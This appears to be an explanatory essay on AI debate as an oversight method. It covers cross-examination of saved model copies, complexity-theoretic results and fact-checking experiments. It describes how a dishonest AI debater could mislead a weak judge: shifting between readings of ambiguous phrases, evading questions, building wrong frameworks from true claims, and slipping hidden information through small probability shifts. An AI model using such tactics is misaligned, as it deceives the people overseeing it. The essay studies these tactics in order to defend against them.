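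The honest debater could also ask what X means. This is enough when X has only two readings, but real phrases often have more. "The displacement due to the iceberg" might refer to the volume of ice under the waterline or to all the water that the ice's weight pushes aside. "Weight" might mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The displaced fluid might even be air. Ten independent choices between two meanings would produce 1,024 readings. If clarifying each choice took a 200-character question and a 200-character answer, the judge would have to read 4,000 characters to interpret a 250-character argument. A dishonest debater is safe as long as two useful readings remain when the judge's time runs out. In the formal version of this problem, the debaters argue about a computation whose states are too long to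 describe.

### The likeness to a motte and bailey

Barnes and colleagues compare this tactic to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* to describe a pattern he saw in postmodernist writing. The inhabitants of a medieval motte-and-bailey castle prefer to live on the open land of the bailey. When attackers press them hard, they retreat to the motte, a dank but strong tower on a mound. Similarly, a writer can assert an exciting claim, retreat to a dull but defensible one under criticism, and return to the exciting claim once the critics have left. In the iceberg debate, X₂ is the bailey and X₁ is the motte.

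Shackel's term "Troll's Truism" fits the iceberg argument more closely. It refers to an ambiguous statement that is trivially true on one reading, which makes the exciting but false reading seem credible. In a later blog post, Shackel gives the example "morality is socially constructed", which sounds radical until the speaker explains that "morality" means only people's beliefs about right and wrong. Shackel adds that, strictly speaking, a motte and bailey is a body of claims and not an argument, so it cannot be a fallacy, and that the retreat need not change the meaning of a word. The iceberg argument, however, depends entirely on such a change.

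Recursive debate also makes the tactic harder to detect. According to Shackel, pointing out a motte and bailey is always fatal to it, because people who know the doctrine can see how its defenders have gone back and forth. The judge of a recursive debate never sees this, because the dishonest debater gives one reading in the branch the debate follows and would have given the other only in a branch it did not follow. There is no record of the inconsistency unless the opponent finds a way to produce one.

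### Questioning a copy

Barnes described to Filan how the team arrived at cross-examination. The original idea was to make debaters write down beforehand every claim they might need, but this was impossible because a hostile opponent can ask about too many things. Paul Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. Developers can do this with an AI system by saving its state and running it again.

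Applied to the argument about X, cross-examination works as follows:

1. The dishonest debater writes an argument that contains X, and the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment.
2. Before objecting, the honest debater asks the copy what X means, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, knowing nothing that happened after it wrote the argument.
4. The honest debater can put the same question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to use.
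5. The honest debater challenges whichever line the answer makes false.
6. If the dishonest debater then switches to another reading, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes from it. A quoted exchange takes the place of an ordinary argument.

The copy must not know which branch the debate has taken, because it would then choose X₁ if the opponent was disputing whether X is true and X₂ if the opponent was disputing whether X implies Y. Without that knowledge it has to guess, and the opponent has not yet chosen a line to attack. The honest debater attacks the inference if the copies always answer X₁, and the claim if they always answer X₂. The copies cannot safely alternate because they cannot communicate. If each copy answers at random, the chance that ten of them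 agree is 1 in 512. Even if each copy gives the same favourite answer 90% of the time, about 65% of sets of ten will contain a contradiction.

In effect, the rule defines what a statement means. It means whatever its writer would have said it meant immediately after writing it.

In the example debate about primes, the honest debater asks for a definition of "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The count is false under that definition, so the honest debater challenges it. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the structure of the argument instead.

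The iceberg debate is about whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. Barnes and colleagues work through three possible replies.

- **Only the ice.** The honest debater attacks the inference. Water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and the argument no longer says that it does.
- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air inside it does not sink but escapes.
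- **Neither, or no answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question to meet any reasonable complaint. If the evasion continues, the honest debater quotes it to the judge as unhelpful behaviour.

The judge still rules on one small step, but now the step comes with a definition. Cross-examination lets a debater who knows the whole argument pick out the one piece of context that matters and give it to the judge, so it is not evidence that people can judge steps correctly without any context.

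### Better answers and better questions

The word "true" also causes difficulties. Barnes and Christiano use the philosophers' example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so people disagree about whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false. The later rules therefore ask judges which of two answers to a question is better. Each debater supports an answer with subquestions and their answers, and can propose other answers to the opponent's subquestions.

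Under these rules, a debater asked about the king's hair can answer that France has no king, and the judge can prefer this to both "yes" and "no". Similarly, "the ice displaces more water but the total stays the same" is a better answer than "the displacement increases". However, which answer is better can depend on what the question is for. If the larger argument depended only on the ice, the shorter answer would be just as good, but a judge who sees only one round may not know whether it does.

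Answers that state probabilities need a different scoring rule. Suppose a claim deserves a probability of 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one set of probabilities over the other. An overconfident debater then gains slightly when right and loses heavily when wrong, so honest probabilities have the best expected score.

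The puzzles were sometimes unclear, and even the debaters could not always tell which simplifications to make. The team therefore introduced a question-definer, a person who answers questions about what the puzzle means. This person knows about as much physics as a judge and can read other puzzles from the same set to learn what they usually assume, but sees neither the debate nor the answer. Not having seen the debate keeps the question-definer from favouring a side, as it does for the copy in cross-examination.

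Barnes and Christiano regarded unclear puzzles as mostly a by-product of their experimental setup. A reader of the original writeup thought the problem was wider, because people who argue about whether viruses are alive usually lack an agreed definition of "alive", not a fact about viruses. The reader suggested that allowing a tie would deal with some of these questions, but not with whether action A or action B is right, where somebody has to choose. In such cases a question-definer can settle the debate by choosing a definition, but the verdict then depends on that choice. In the same discussion, a member of the team was fairly comfortable with defining debaters' statements by the answers a copy would give, but less sure how to define the question that starts the debate. Its meaning would have to come from the person who asked it, who may not have thought about the relevant distinctions.

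### Evasion, instability and honest mistakes

Barnes and colleagues point out that judges cannot simply rule against whoever makes an ambiguous statement, because honest debaters make them too. Cross-examination should affect the two sides differently, because an honest debater has a single reading on which every line of the argument holds and loses nothing by committing to it.

The rule that lets a questioner choose among ten answers still creates a risk for honest debaters. If an honest copy words its answer badly 5% of the time, at least one of ten answers will be bad about 40% of the time. A dishonest opponent can quote that answer and call it a contradiction. The judge then has to decide whether two short definitions conflict, which may be hard without knowing the subject.

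Evasive answers are harder to handle. A copy might reply that a question is badly framed and that the claim is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues answer that debaters must make specific claims at some point to argue for a conclusion, and that they cannot later use a claim they refused to commit to, because the opponent can quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues call this argument "hand-wavy" and accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency may defeat it. The judge also has to recognise when a refusal is unreasonable, because an honest debater would also refuse some questions, such as whether the King of France is bald.

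There may also be no stable way to play the game. A dishonest debater does best if its answers match those of its copies, so that nobody can show a contradiction, but are unpredictable to its opponent. These aims conflict because the opponent is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if their moves differ, and they cannot confer in secret. The other team can predict a fixed move and beat it, while random moves usually fail to match. Barnes and colleagues think that cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Training might then produce strange behaviour or never settle. This probably matters less between honest debaters, which gain nothing from being unpredictable, but training would first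 have to produce honest debaters.

Another reader doubted that copies of one model would know everything about each other's arguments, since each might reasonably spend its effort on its own side of the case. Barnes's answer, given to Filan, is that the debaters would share activations (the model's internal calculations) as well as being copies. This knowledge hardly matters for a phrase with two readings, because the honest debater can just ask which one is meant. It matters more when an argument has too many unclear phrases to ask about and the honest debater has to predict the answers.

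### Standing in for a copy

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had to approximate the rule. One method was backtracking. If a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the debate returned to that statement and continued from there with the answer fixed. This required good faith, because a losing debater could keep backtracking forever.

The other method used teams of two. In the first version, a debater could challenge an answer that seemed to depend on later events. The opponent's partner, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate and some notes, answered the same question. The challenger's partner then guessed who had given which answer, and a correct guess won the debate. The researchers had not tested this version when they published the writeup. A reader noticed that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance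 of winning should challenge. In the version Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, the partner sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the question directly, with no guessing. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

Both methods also change what the experiment measures. A partner who misreads the notes may give a different answer even though the debater was honest, and a saved copy of an AI system would not make that mistake.

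### What the team observed

The debates showed that recursion exposes ambiguity and that dishonest debaters can exploit it, even with concepts as simple as volume. The evidence that cross-examination solves the problem is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues write that it seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but neither they nor Barnes and Christiano report how often judges were right with and without it. Most of the 2019 testing was done within the team, which was still finding easy ways to break its own rules. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work.

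Tougher tests were under way in August 2020, when Barnes, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, invited people who were good at physics, argument and deception to try to beat trained honest debaters. Judges from an online marketplace would have five minutes to judge the final round. Many online workers had been careless or reasoned poorly, so the team came to accept only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would still be hard for them.

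By December the team had found obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate, and had no rule to deal with them. In 2021 Barnes still thought that changes to the rules had fixed the problem of ambiguity. Barnes had watched many debates, but the team never published a comparison that would confirm this view.

### Cross-examination with language models

Language models are easy to copy, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which they cross-examine saved copies of each other in a recursive debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate and make it commit to whether a statement is true, and discusses what this would add in theory.

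*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) identifies a weakness in a related formal method. One debater estimates the probability of each successive bit in a computation, and independent copies of both debaters supply the random numbers that turn these estimates into bits. The opponent can dispute an estimate, but the verifier rejects only errors above a certain size. A debater can therefore shift many estimates slightly, still win, and use the shifts to convey information unrelated to the dispute. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Questioning copies does not prevent this, because each estimate is accurate enough to pass.

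Short statements have caused the same trouble in recent training experiments, which use neither recursion nor cross-examination. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions in front of a weaker judge. Without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but sometimes prevented critics from explaining themselves clearly. Cross-examination might ease this, since a critic could clarify a statement outside the judge's view and quote only one answer, but the researchers did not test it.

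In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against factual claims over three rounds, and human judges could question either debater during their turns. A debater who answers such a question has seen the whole exchange so far and can choose the most convenient definition. The answer gives the judge a clarification, but it doesn't show which definition the debater would have committed to before seeing the later arguments.

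The closest test with language models took place outside debate. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for contradictions in a model's explanation by asking follow-up questions. In one example, a person at a charity dinner donates items for auction, another hands out flyers, and the question is "Who is giving?" The model explained that the donor was giving items and the other person was "giving information", then chose the person with the flyers. The tool asked whether donating items implies giving them. As with the iceberg, the explanation relied on a word, here "giving", that covered two different things.

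The tool extracts simple statements from the question and the explanation, then has a language model turn them into yes-or-no questions. Human raters assessed the results for 20 starting questions, giving a follow-up question full marks if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. At least two of three raters gave full marks to 45% of the follow-up questions from the best version of the tool, compared with at most 38% when a language model wrote the questions without the extraction step. These results are from 2025 and used models that were already old, so current models would probably ask better questions. The raters judged the quality of the questions, not how often they exposed a contradiction. The model that answered the questions also had no opponent to deceive and no reason to keep its meaning vague.

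## A computation whose states are too long to describe to the judge

In the iceberg debates, a phrase of a few words stood in for a concept that would have taken much longer to define. The theory of debate contains an exact version of this problem, in which the debaters argue about a long computation. If the judge can read all of the computer's memory at one moment, they can check the next step without any other context, but if they can read only part of it, a debater can use the same trick as in the iceberg debates.

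### Halving a long computation

The state of a computation is everything in the machine's memory at one moment, including its place in the program. A fixed rule turns each state into the next. Suppose the rule is to multiply a number by 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 7. Starting from 1, the states are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. After 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, the state is 4.

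A dishonest debater claims that it is 5. Under the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed for long simulations, this debater must also name the state halfway through. The opponent says which half is wrong, and the debaters do the same with that half. In this example, the dishonest debater always picks a middle state that makes the later half correct, so the opponent always disputes the earlier half:

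| Round | Disputed claim | Middle state claimed | True middle state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 becomes 5 in 1,048,576 steps | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 becomes 6 in 524,288 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 becomes 5 in 262,144 steps | 6 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 1 becomes 6 in 2 steps | 2 | 3 |

After 20 halvings, the dishonest debater is defending the claim that 1 becomes 2 in a single step. The judge multiplies 1 by 3, gets 3, and rules against the debater.

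Telling the truth about the middle state in round 1 would not have helped, because 524,288 further steps from 2 lead to 4, not 5. No other number would have helped either, because if both halves were correct, the whole claim would be too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who set out the protocol formally in 2023, prove that it works by applying this argument to every round. The honest opponent can always point to a false half, and the last false half is a single step.

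The judge needs only the two states and the rule. How the machine reached the first state doesn't matter, because a state by definition includes everything that can affect what happens next. Ought's participants could not count on having all the relevant context, because two lines from a film review leave out much that bears on the conclusion.

### The limit set by memory

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The machine can run for any length of time. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is in PSPACE, because a program can try the possible games one at a time and erase each before starting the next. Counting the primes among 2^n numbers is also in PSPACE, because the program only has to store the current number and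 a running total.

Halving works well for such problems. A machine with s bits of memory has at most 2^s states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would loop forever, so a machine that finishes does so in fewer than 2^s steps. It therefore takes s halvings to narrow the dispute to one step. With 1,000 bits of memory, the debate takes at most 1,000 rounds and about a million bits of text, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe.

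Irving and colleagues prove that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. If the same judge only reads one AI system's answer and supporting argument, the judge can settle only problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. Barnes and colleagues explain that ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because a program could work out who wins by searching through all possible debates one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript.

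### A middle state with two readings

Barnes and colleagues then consider a machine whose state is longer than the whole transcript. If a state has a million bits and the judge can read only ten thousand, even the fullest description the judge can read matches 2^990,000 different states.

Suppose the machine follows the multiplication rule, the judge can learn only whether a state is odd or even, and a debater claims that the machine went from odd to even to odd in two steps. Each step looks possible, because 3 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 5. But these are the only odd-to-even and even-to-odd steps under the rule, so the middle state would have to be 2 for the first step and 4 for the second. No starting state gives the claimed sequence. A dishonest debater can still defend whichever step the opponent disputes, as the iceberg debater could defend either line of the argument by changing what "the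 iceberg" meant.

One question would settle the matter here because there are only three even states to choose from. When states are very long, one question is enough only in the first round. The starting state is known exactly, since it is just the question and an empty memory, and the debater's claimed final state can be equally simple. Barnes and colleagues reason that exactly one middle state follows from the start and, assuming no two states ever lead to the same state, exactly one leads to the claimed end. If the claim is false, these two middle states differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks for the value of that bit, and either answer makes one of the halves false.

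This method fails in later rounds. Suppose the answer was that bit 731,402 is 0, and the honest debater now disputes the first half. The end of that half is specified only as a state where bit 731,402 is 0, and an enormous number of states fit this description. After another round or two, the start of the disputed stretch may be just as vague. Exponentially many middle states may then be consistent with the description of the start, and exponentially many with the description of the end, even if no state is consistent with both. The honest debater then has no single pair of states to compare, and so no single bit to ask about.

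Each further answer might rule out half of the remaining states. Ten thousand answers would use up the judge's reading time and still leave most of a million bits undetermined. The dishonest debater can also choose each answer after hearing the question, so that both halves stay defensible. Barnes and colleagues conclude that no polynomial number of questions is guaranteed to find the flaw.

The missing information is the part of the state that the judge never saw. In an English argument, the equivalent is everything the debater would have to add to a short phrase to make its meaning precise.

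### Fixing the state by questioning copies

Cross-examination fixes the values of the missing bits. In the odd-and-even example, a saved copy of the dishonest debater must name the even number without being told which step the opponent will dispute. If it answers 2, the second step is false, because 2 becomes 6. If it answers 4, the first step is false, because no odd number becomes 4.

For a long computation, the argument runs as follows:

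1. For every moment of the computation and every bit of the state, consider the answer that copies saved at the start of the debate would give more than half the time. Together these answers spell out a complete sequence of states, although nobody writes it down.
2. The sequence begins with the true starting state and ends with a false final state, so somewhere it breaks the machine's rule.
3. The honest debater is a copy of the same model and can predict these answers. It therefore knows where the sequence breaks the rule, and uses halving to steer the debate there.
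4. The judge reads only the few bits involved in that step. If the dishonest debater gives the values in the sequence, the step is visibly wrong.
5. If the dishonest debater changes one of the values, the honest debater asks fresh copies about that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

The last point holds even if the copies aren't very consistent. If each copy gives the majority answer only 60% of the time, at least one of ten copies will give it in 99.99% of cases.

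With this addition, debate can settle problems in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), where a solution may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a map with 2^100 countries can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and a short rule describes which countries border each other. The debater who says yes could never write out the colouring, but its copies can each give the colour of one country. If the colouring is faulty, the opponent names two neighbours with the same colour. The judge uses the rule to check that they are neighbours and asks a separate copy for the colour of each. Separate copies are needed because a single copy asked about both countries could give two different colours. A copy asked about only one country isn't told which neighbour the opponent named.

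The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. One has to choose a colour for each of 2^100 countries, and the other has to find a matching pair among them. Real debaters may be unable to find a flaw they know exists, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 blog post, extends this kind of analysis to other oversight schemes. It defines a scheme as reaching a class of problems if a human can follow some strategy under which every optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly, whether or not the human can check the answers. One reader objected that physical machines presumably cannot solve problems outside P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If so, nobody can build the optimal debaters these arguments describe, and the arguments don't establish that the debaters we can build are safe. Another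 replied that it is still useful to know what would happen if training worked perfectly. Both points seem right. The theorems show that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor, but not whether a trained model would find the flaw.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed part of this difficulty by considering only polynomial-length computations. Their "doubly-efficient" debate uses the simple protocol described earlier, in which one debater writes out every step and the other points to a wrong one. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater does only about T log T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

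The debaters no longer need recursion, because every intermediate result is written down. For the computation of 2^20 steps, one debater writes about a million entries and the other replies with a single 20-bit address. Halving can handle much longer computations, because this method requires writing out every entry, and an AI system can write a million entries but not 2^100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only computations that a person could have checked by reading the whole transcript.

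*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts exactly how much a judge has to read. The paper models the computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each compute one bit from two others. For a circuit with 2^20 gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 for the address of the disputed gate, one for its output and two for its inputs. The paper also shows that for any problem ordinary debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. To achieve this, one debater writes out what the judge would have computed, and the other points to a mistake in it.

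These savings depend on knowing which earlier entries a step relies on. In a circuit, the wiring determines this. When the step is a human judgement, those entries make up the question the person has to answer. Someone deciding whether a contract clause is fair may need a definition from page 2 and an exception from page 60, and the opponent can point to both. But if the clause's fairness depends on the whole contract, the question is as long as the contract and there are no savings.

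People also disagree, and the 2023 paper handles this by having debaters predict how often people would give a certain answer. In one example, a researcher asks an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. One debater excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The raters can ignore the rest of the review, but they must still understand the study.

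Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long computation, so the proof requires that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of ratings then grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. In the published proof it is 192 × (150K)² × ln 100, or about 20 million when K is 1. That could be too many to be practical, although the constants come from a proof of principle and a working system could probably manage with far fewer.

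### Human judgement as a black box

An older theorem seems to make the second debater unnecessary. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that one untrusted system can convince a judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, if the judge can ask it random questions. The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1, but the judge can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as 17. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a judge who tests a random point will almost certainly detect a false polynomial.

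This method fails if one of the steps is a human judgement, because the method requires an answer even when the first bit of the question is replaced by a number such as 17. A person can say whether a clause is fair but can't answer a question altered in that way, and we have no formula for people's answers from which to calculate the result.

A result "relativises" if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers. In June 2025, Irving argued that debate results need this property because human judgement enters the theory as an oracle. Shamir's theorem does not relativise, but the halving protocol does, because the judge can put the last disputed question to the oracle.

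Debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth, so Chen and colleagues looked for a method that needs only one system. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on a million human answers all being right, a judge with no opponent to point out the wrong one would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the computation to be robust. If at least 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the output, 300 random checks will find a wrong one about 95% of the time. They also cover oracles that have a suitable formula, such as a database converted into a low-degree polynomial.

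Spot checks can also miss errors because later questions in a computation often depend on earlier answers. A judge can consult a person to confirm that the answer to question x is y, but this doesn't show that x was the right question to ask at that point. To establish this, Chen and colleagues need extra rounds of proof, along with checksums that tie the system to its earlier answers. Similarly, a person who judges one step of an argument in isolation may answer a question correctly even though it was the wrong one to ask.

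The theorems hold for every oracle, including one whose answers are mistaken. They guarantee only that debate gives the same output as the full computation would with the same human answers. Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a very large computation, and warns that systematic human bias can corrupt the computation. When a step is a human judgement, the "correct" answer in these theorems is whatever the person says when asked. If someone who sees only one clause of a contract calls it fair, but would call it unfair after reading the rest, "fair" counts as the correct answer.

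## True claims that add up to a false account

A debater may be able to mislead a judge just by selecting and arranging true, unambiguous claims. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for statements that are technically true but mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what they imply in conversation. Recursive debate is vulnerable to this because a judge who rules correctly on every subclaim will approve them all.

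### A wrong framework built from true claims

In Barnes and colleagues' debates about physics puzzles, dishonest debaters often broke a puzzle down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack the opponent's case than when the honest debater built a case. This was one reason Barnes and colleagues required both debaters to write their own argument.

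The puzzle about the ice cube with an air bubble can illustrate the tactic. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and, as in the iceberg example, 800 cm³ of ice and 100 cm³ of air lie below the waterline. A dishonest debater says that the water level falls when the ice melts, and offers three subclaims:

- The trapped air takes up 100 cm³ below the waterline.
- The air escapes when the ice melts.
- Ice shrinks when it melts.

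All three claims are true, and each is a reason to expect the water level to fall. An honest debater who challenges any of them will lose. The framework leaves out the ice above the water. The 900 grams of ice fill about 981 cm³ and the air adds 100, but only 900 cm³ sits below the waterline. The other 181 cm³ or so joins the water on melting. Adding that 181, then subtracting 100 for the air and 81 for the shrinkage, gives zero, so the level does not change.

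Asking a saved copy of the debater for definitions would not expose the flaw in this argument. Every word keeps the same meaning throughout, so every copy can answer consistently and truthfully.

### Asking whether the claims support the answer

By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had added a remedy called meta-debate. Every argument now includes an extra question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" This makes the support question a branch of the tree, so an honest debater who finds no false subclaim can steer the debate there and argue that the implication is misleading. In the ice example, the honest debater would accept all three subclaims, add the missing 181 cm³ and do the sum.

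The earlier rules already let debaters object to an argument's overall structure. Meta-debate adds a standing question to every round for such objections, which makes the tree larger. If every node has two subclaims, the tree has about as many inferences as leaves, so the number of places a flaw could occur roughly doubles, though the debate still follows only one path.

The judge also needs to see both rival answers and all the subclaims side by side to decide which answer they support, whereas one line is enough to ask whether a subclaim is true. If the step is defeasible, even these may not be enough. Someone who reads only the three lines about the ice cube has a fair reason to think that the level falls, until somebody mentions the ice above the water.

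The remedy therefore depends on an honest debater who knows what is missing and can say it briefly. This is easy in the ice cube example. The experts in Ought's film-review experiment also knew what was missing, but the rules didn't let them say it. Each new argument also brings its own support question, so a dispute about what some claims jointly imply can run for several rounds. It ends when the judge can see the implication unaided, for example when the only step left is addition. Barnes and Christiano give no figures on how often judges were right with or without meta-debate.

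### Fact checks in invented worlds

In a small 2026 experiment, a judge got help checking whether single claims were true, but not what those claims supported. One researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, history and unsolved problems. The researcher then generated 106 questions that each required combining several facts, with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one for each.

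Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated the answers for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, read the whole debate but never saw the description. It could send a limited number of the debaters' claims to a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model that could see the description. The fact-checker labeled each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it or not addressed.

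With three debates per question, each condition had 318 verdicts. The dishonest debater won this often:

| Fact checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. To find out why, the researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them.

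About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began when the fact-checker rejected a true or nearly true claim from the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text records the payment but doesn't mention any dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The fact-checker rejected the whole claim because of those two words, answering "no", which undermined the honest debater's case.

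About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors came from true claims that were beside the point. The judge picked such a claim from the dishonest debater's case, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. One question, for example, was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The blockade had strengthened it. The Compact had built an iron industry that outproduced its old bronze industry, while the Confederacy had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater's case included the claim that the Confederacy still controlled the mountain passes. Confirming this would not help a judge much, because the answer depends on how much the passes were still worth.

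The larger judge's errors rose from 6 to 28 with a single check, which is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's rise from 59 to 68 could easily be chance, though its rise to 83 with two checks is more convincing. When the researcher gave the larger judge 20 checks, the dishonest side won none of the 39 debates. Many checks may therefore undo the harm, but 39 debates are too few to be sure. If the true error rate were still 5.3%, the judge would get all 39 right about one time in eight.

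This is a single small study that used models well behind current ones and a fact-checker that made mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how often debate would fail in practice. The researcher thought the wrongly rejected claims looked more like a flaw in the design than a deep problem. A better fact-checker should prevent most of these rejections. Confirmed but irrelevant claims are more worrying, since even a perfect fact-checker would confirm them. The larger judge made this mistake less often, so capable judges may mostly avoid it, though the dishonest debater had not been trained to exploit it.

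### Checking a text one fact at a time

Automated fact-checking depends on a similar assumption. Language models write long answers that mix true and false statements. A common way to grade such an answer, used by FActScore (2023), is to split it into "atomic" facts, check each one against a source and report the share that pass. Like recursive debate, this method replaces one hard judgment with many easy ones, but it has no opponent to object to how the facts fit together.

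Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, point out that these scores treat a paragraph as true if each of its facts is true. Their counterexamples involve people who share a name. A model may combine facts about two namesakes into one biography, which then describes no real person even though each sentence is true of one of them. FActScore overrates such texts. Chiang and Lee devised a corrected score, and four widely used open models scored more than 10% lower on it than on FActScore.

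### Making a claim stand alone

An obvious repair, called decontextualization, is to write the missing context into each claim. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, take the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" from a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a document about another Ann Jansson could confirm the new sentence. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" avoids this. Adding the footballer's date of birth and club would identify her more exactly, but few documents mention them, and a fact-checker that cannot confirm the date of birth may reject the whole claim.

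Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two conditions. First, the rewritten claim, read on its own, must be true in exactly the circumstances in which the original was true in its original context. Second, of the rewritings that meet the first condition, it must be the one that the most documents fully support. They call the result a molecular fact.

They compared three ways of rewriting on 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and was based on a document about the right person.

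| Rewriting | Average length | All claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Simple instruction to add context | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Cautious instruction from an earlier system | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |

All three helped, but the fact-checker still missed more than 60% of the unsupported claims. The biographies were chosen for their ambiguous names, which made the test hard. When Gunjal and Durrett examined 25 claims by hand, 24% of the molecular facts were still ambiguous and another 24% contained more information than necessary.

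To measure the harm of adding too much, they generated documents that supported every fact in an answer except one. If the rewriter had needlessly put the missing fact into another claim, that claim failed too. This affected 1.7% to 9.6% of claims, depending on the instruction. The rates are low, but a long answer contains dozens of facts, and rejecting a claim with added details doesn't reveal which part was wrong. The words "without dispute" caused the same problem in the fictional-worlds experiment. In the theory of debate, the drawback of adding context to a question is that the judge has more to read, but in practice each added detail can also make a claim fail the check.

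Readers also can't easily tell from a claim's wording whether it has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which the host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker may find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and rule the claim false. By contrast, a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete, but only one court fits that description.

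Metropolitansky and Larson therefore judge a claim's context by its effect on the verdict. Their test has three steps:

1. Take the extracted claim C and write a second version, C_max, with as much of the surrounding context as possible.
2. Search the web for evidence on each version separately.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports each version, and compare the verdicts.

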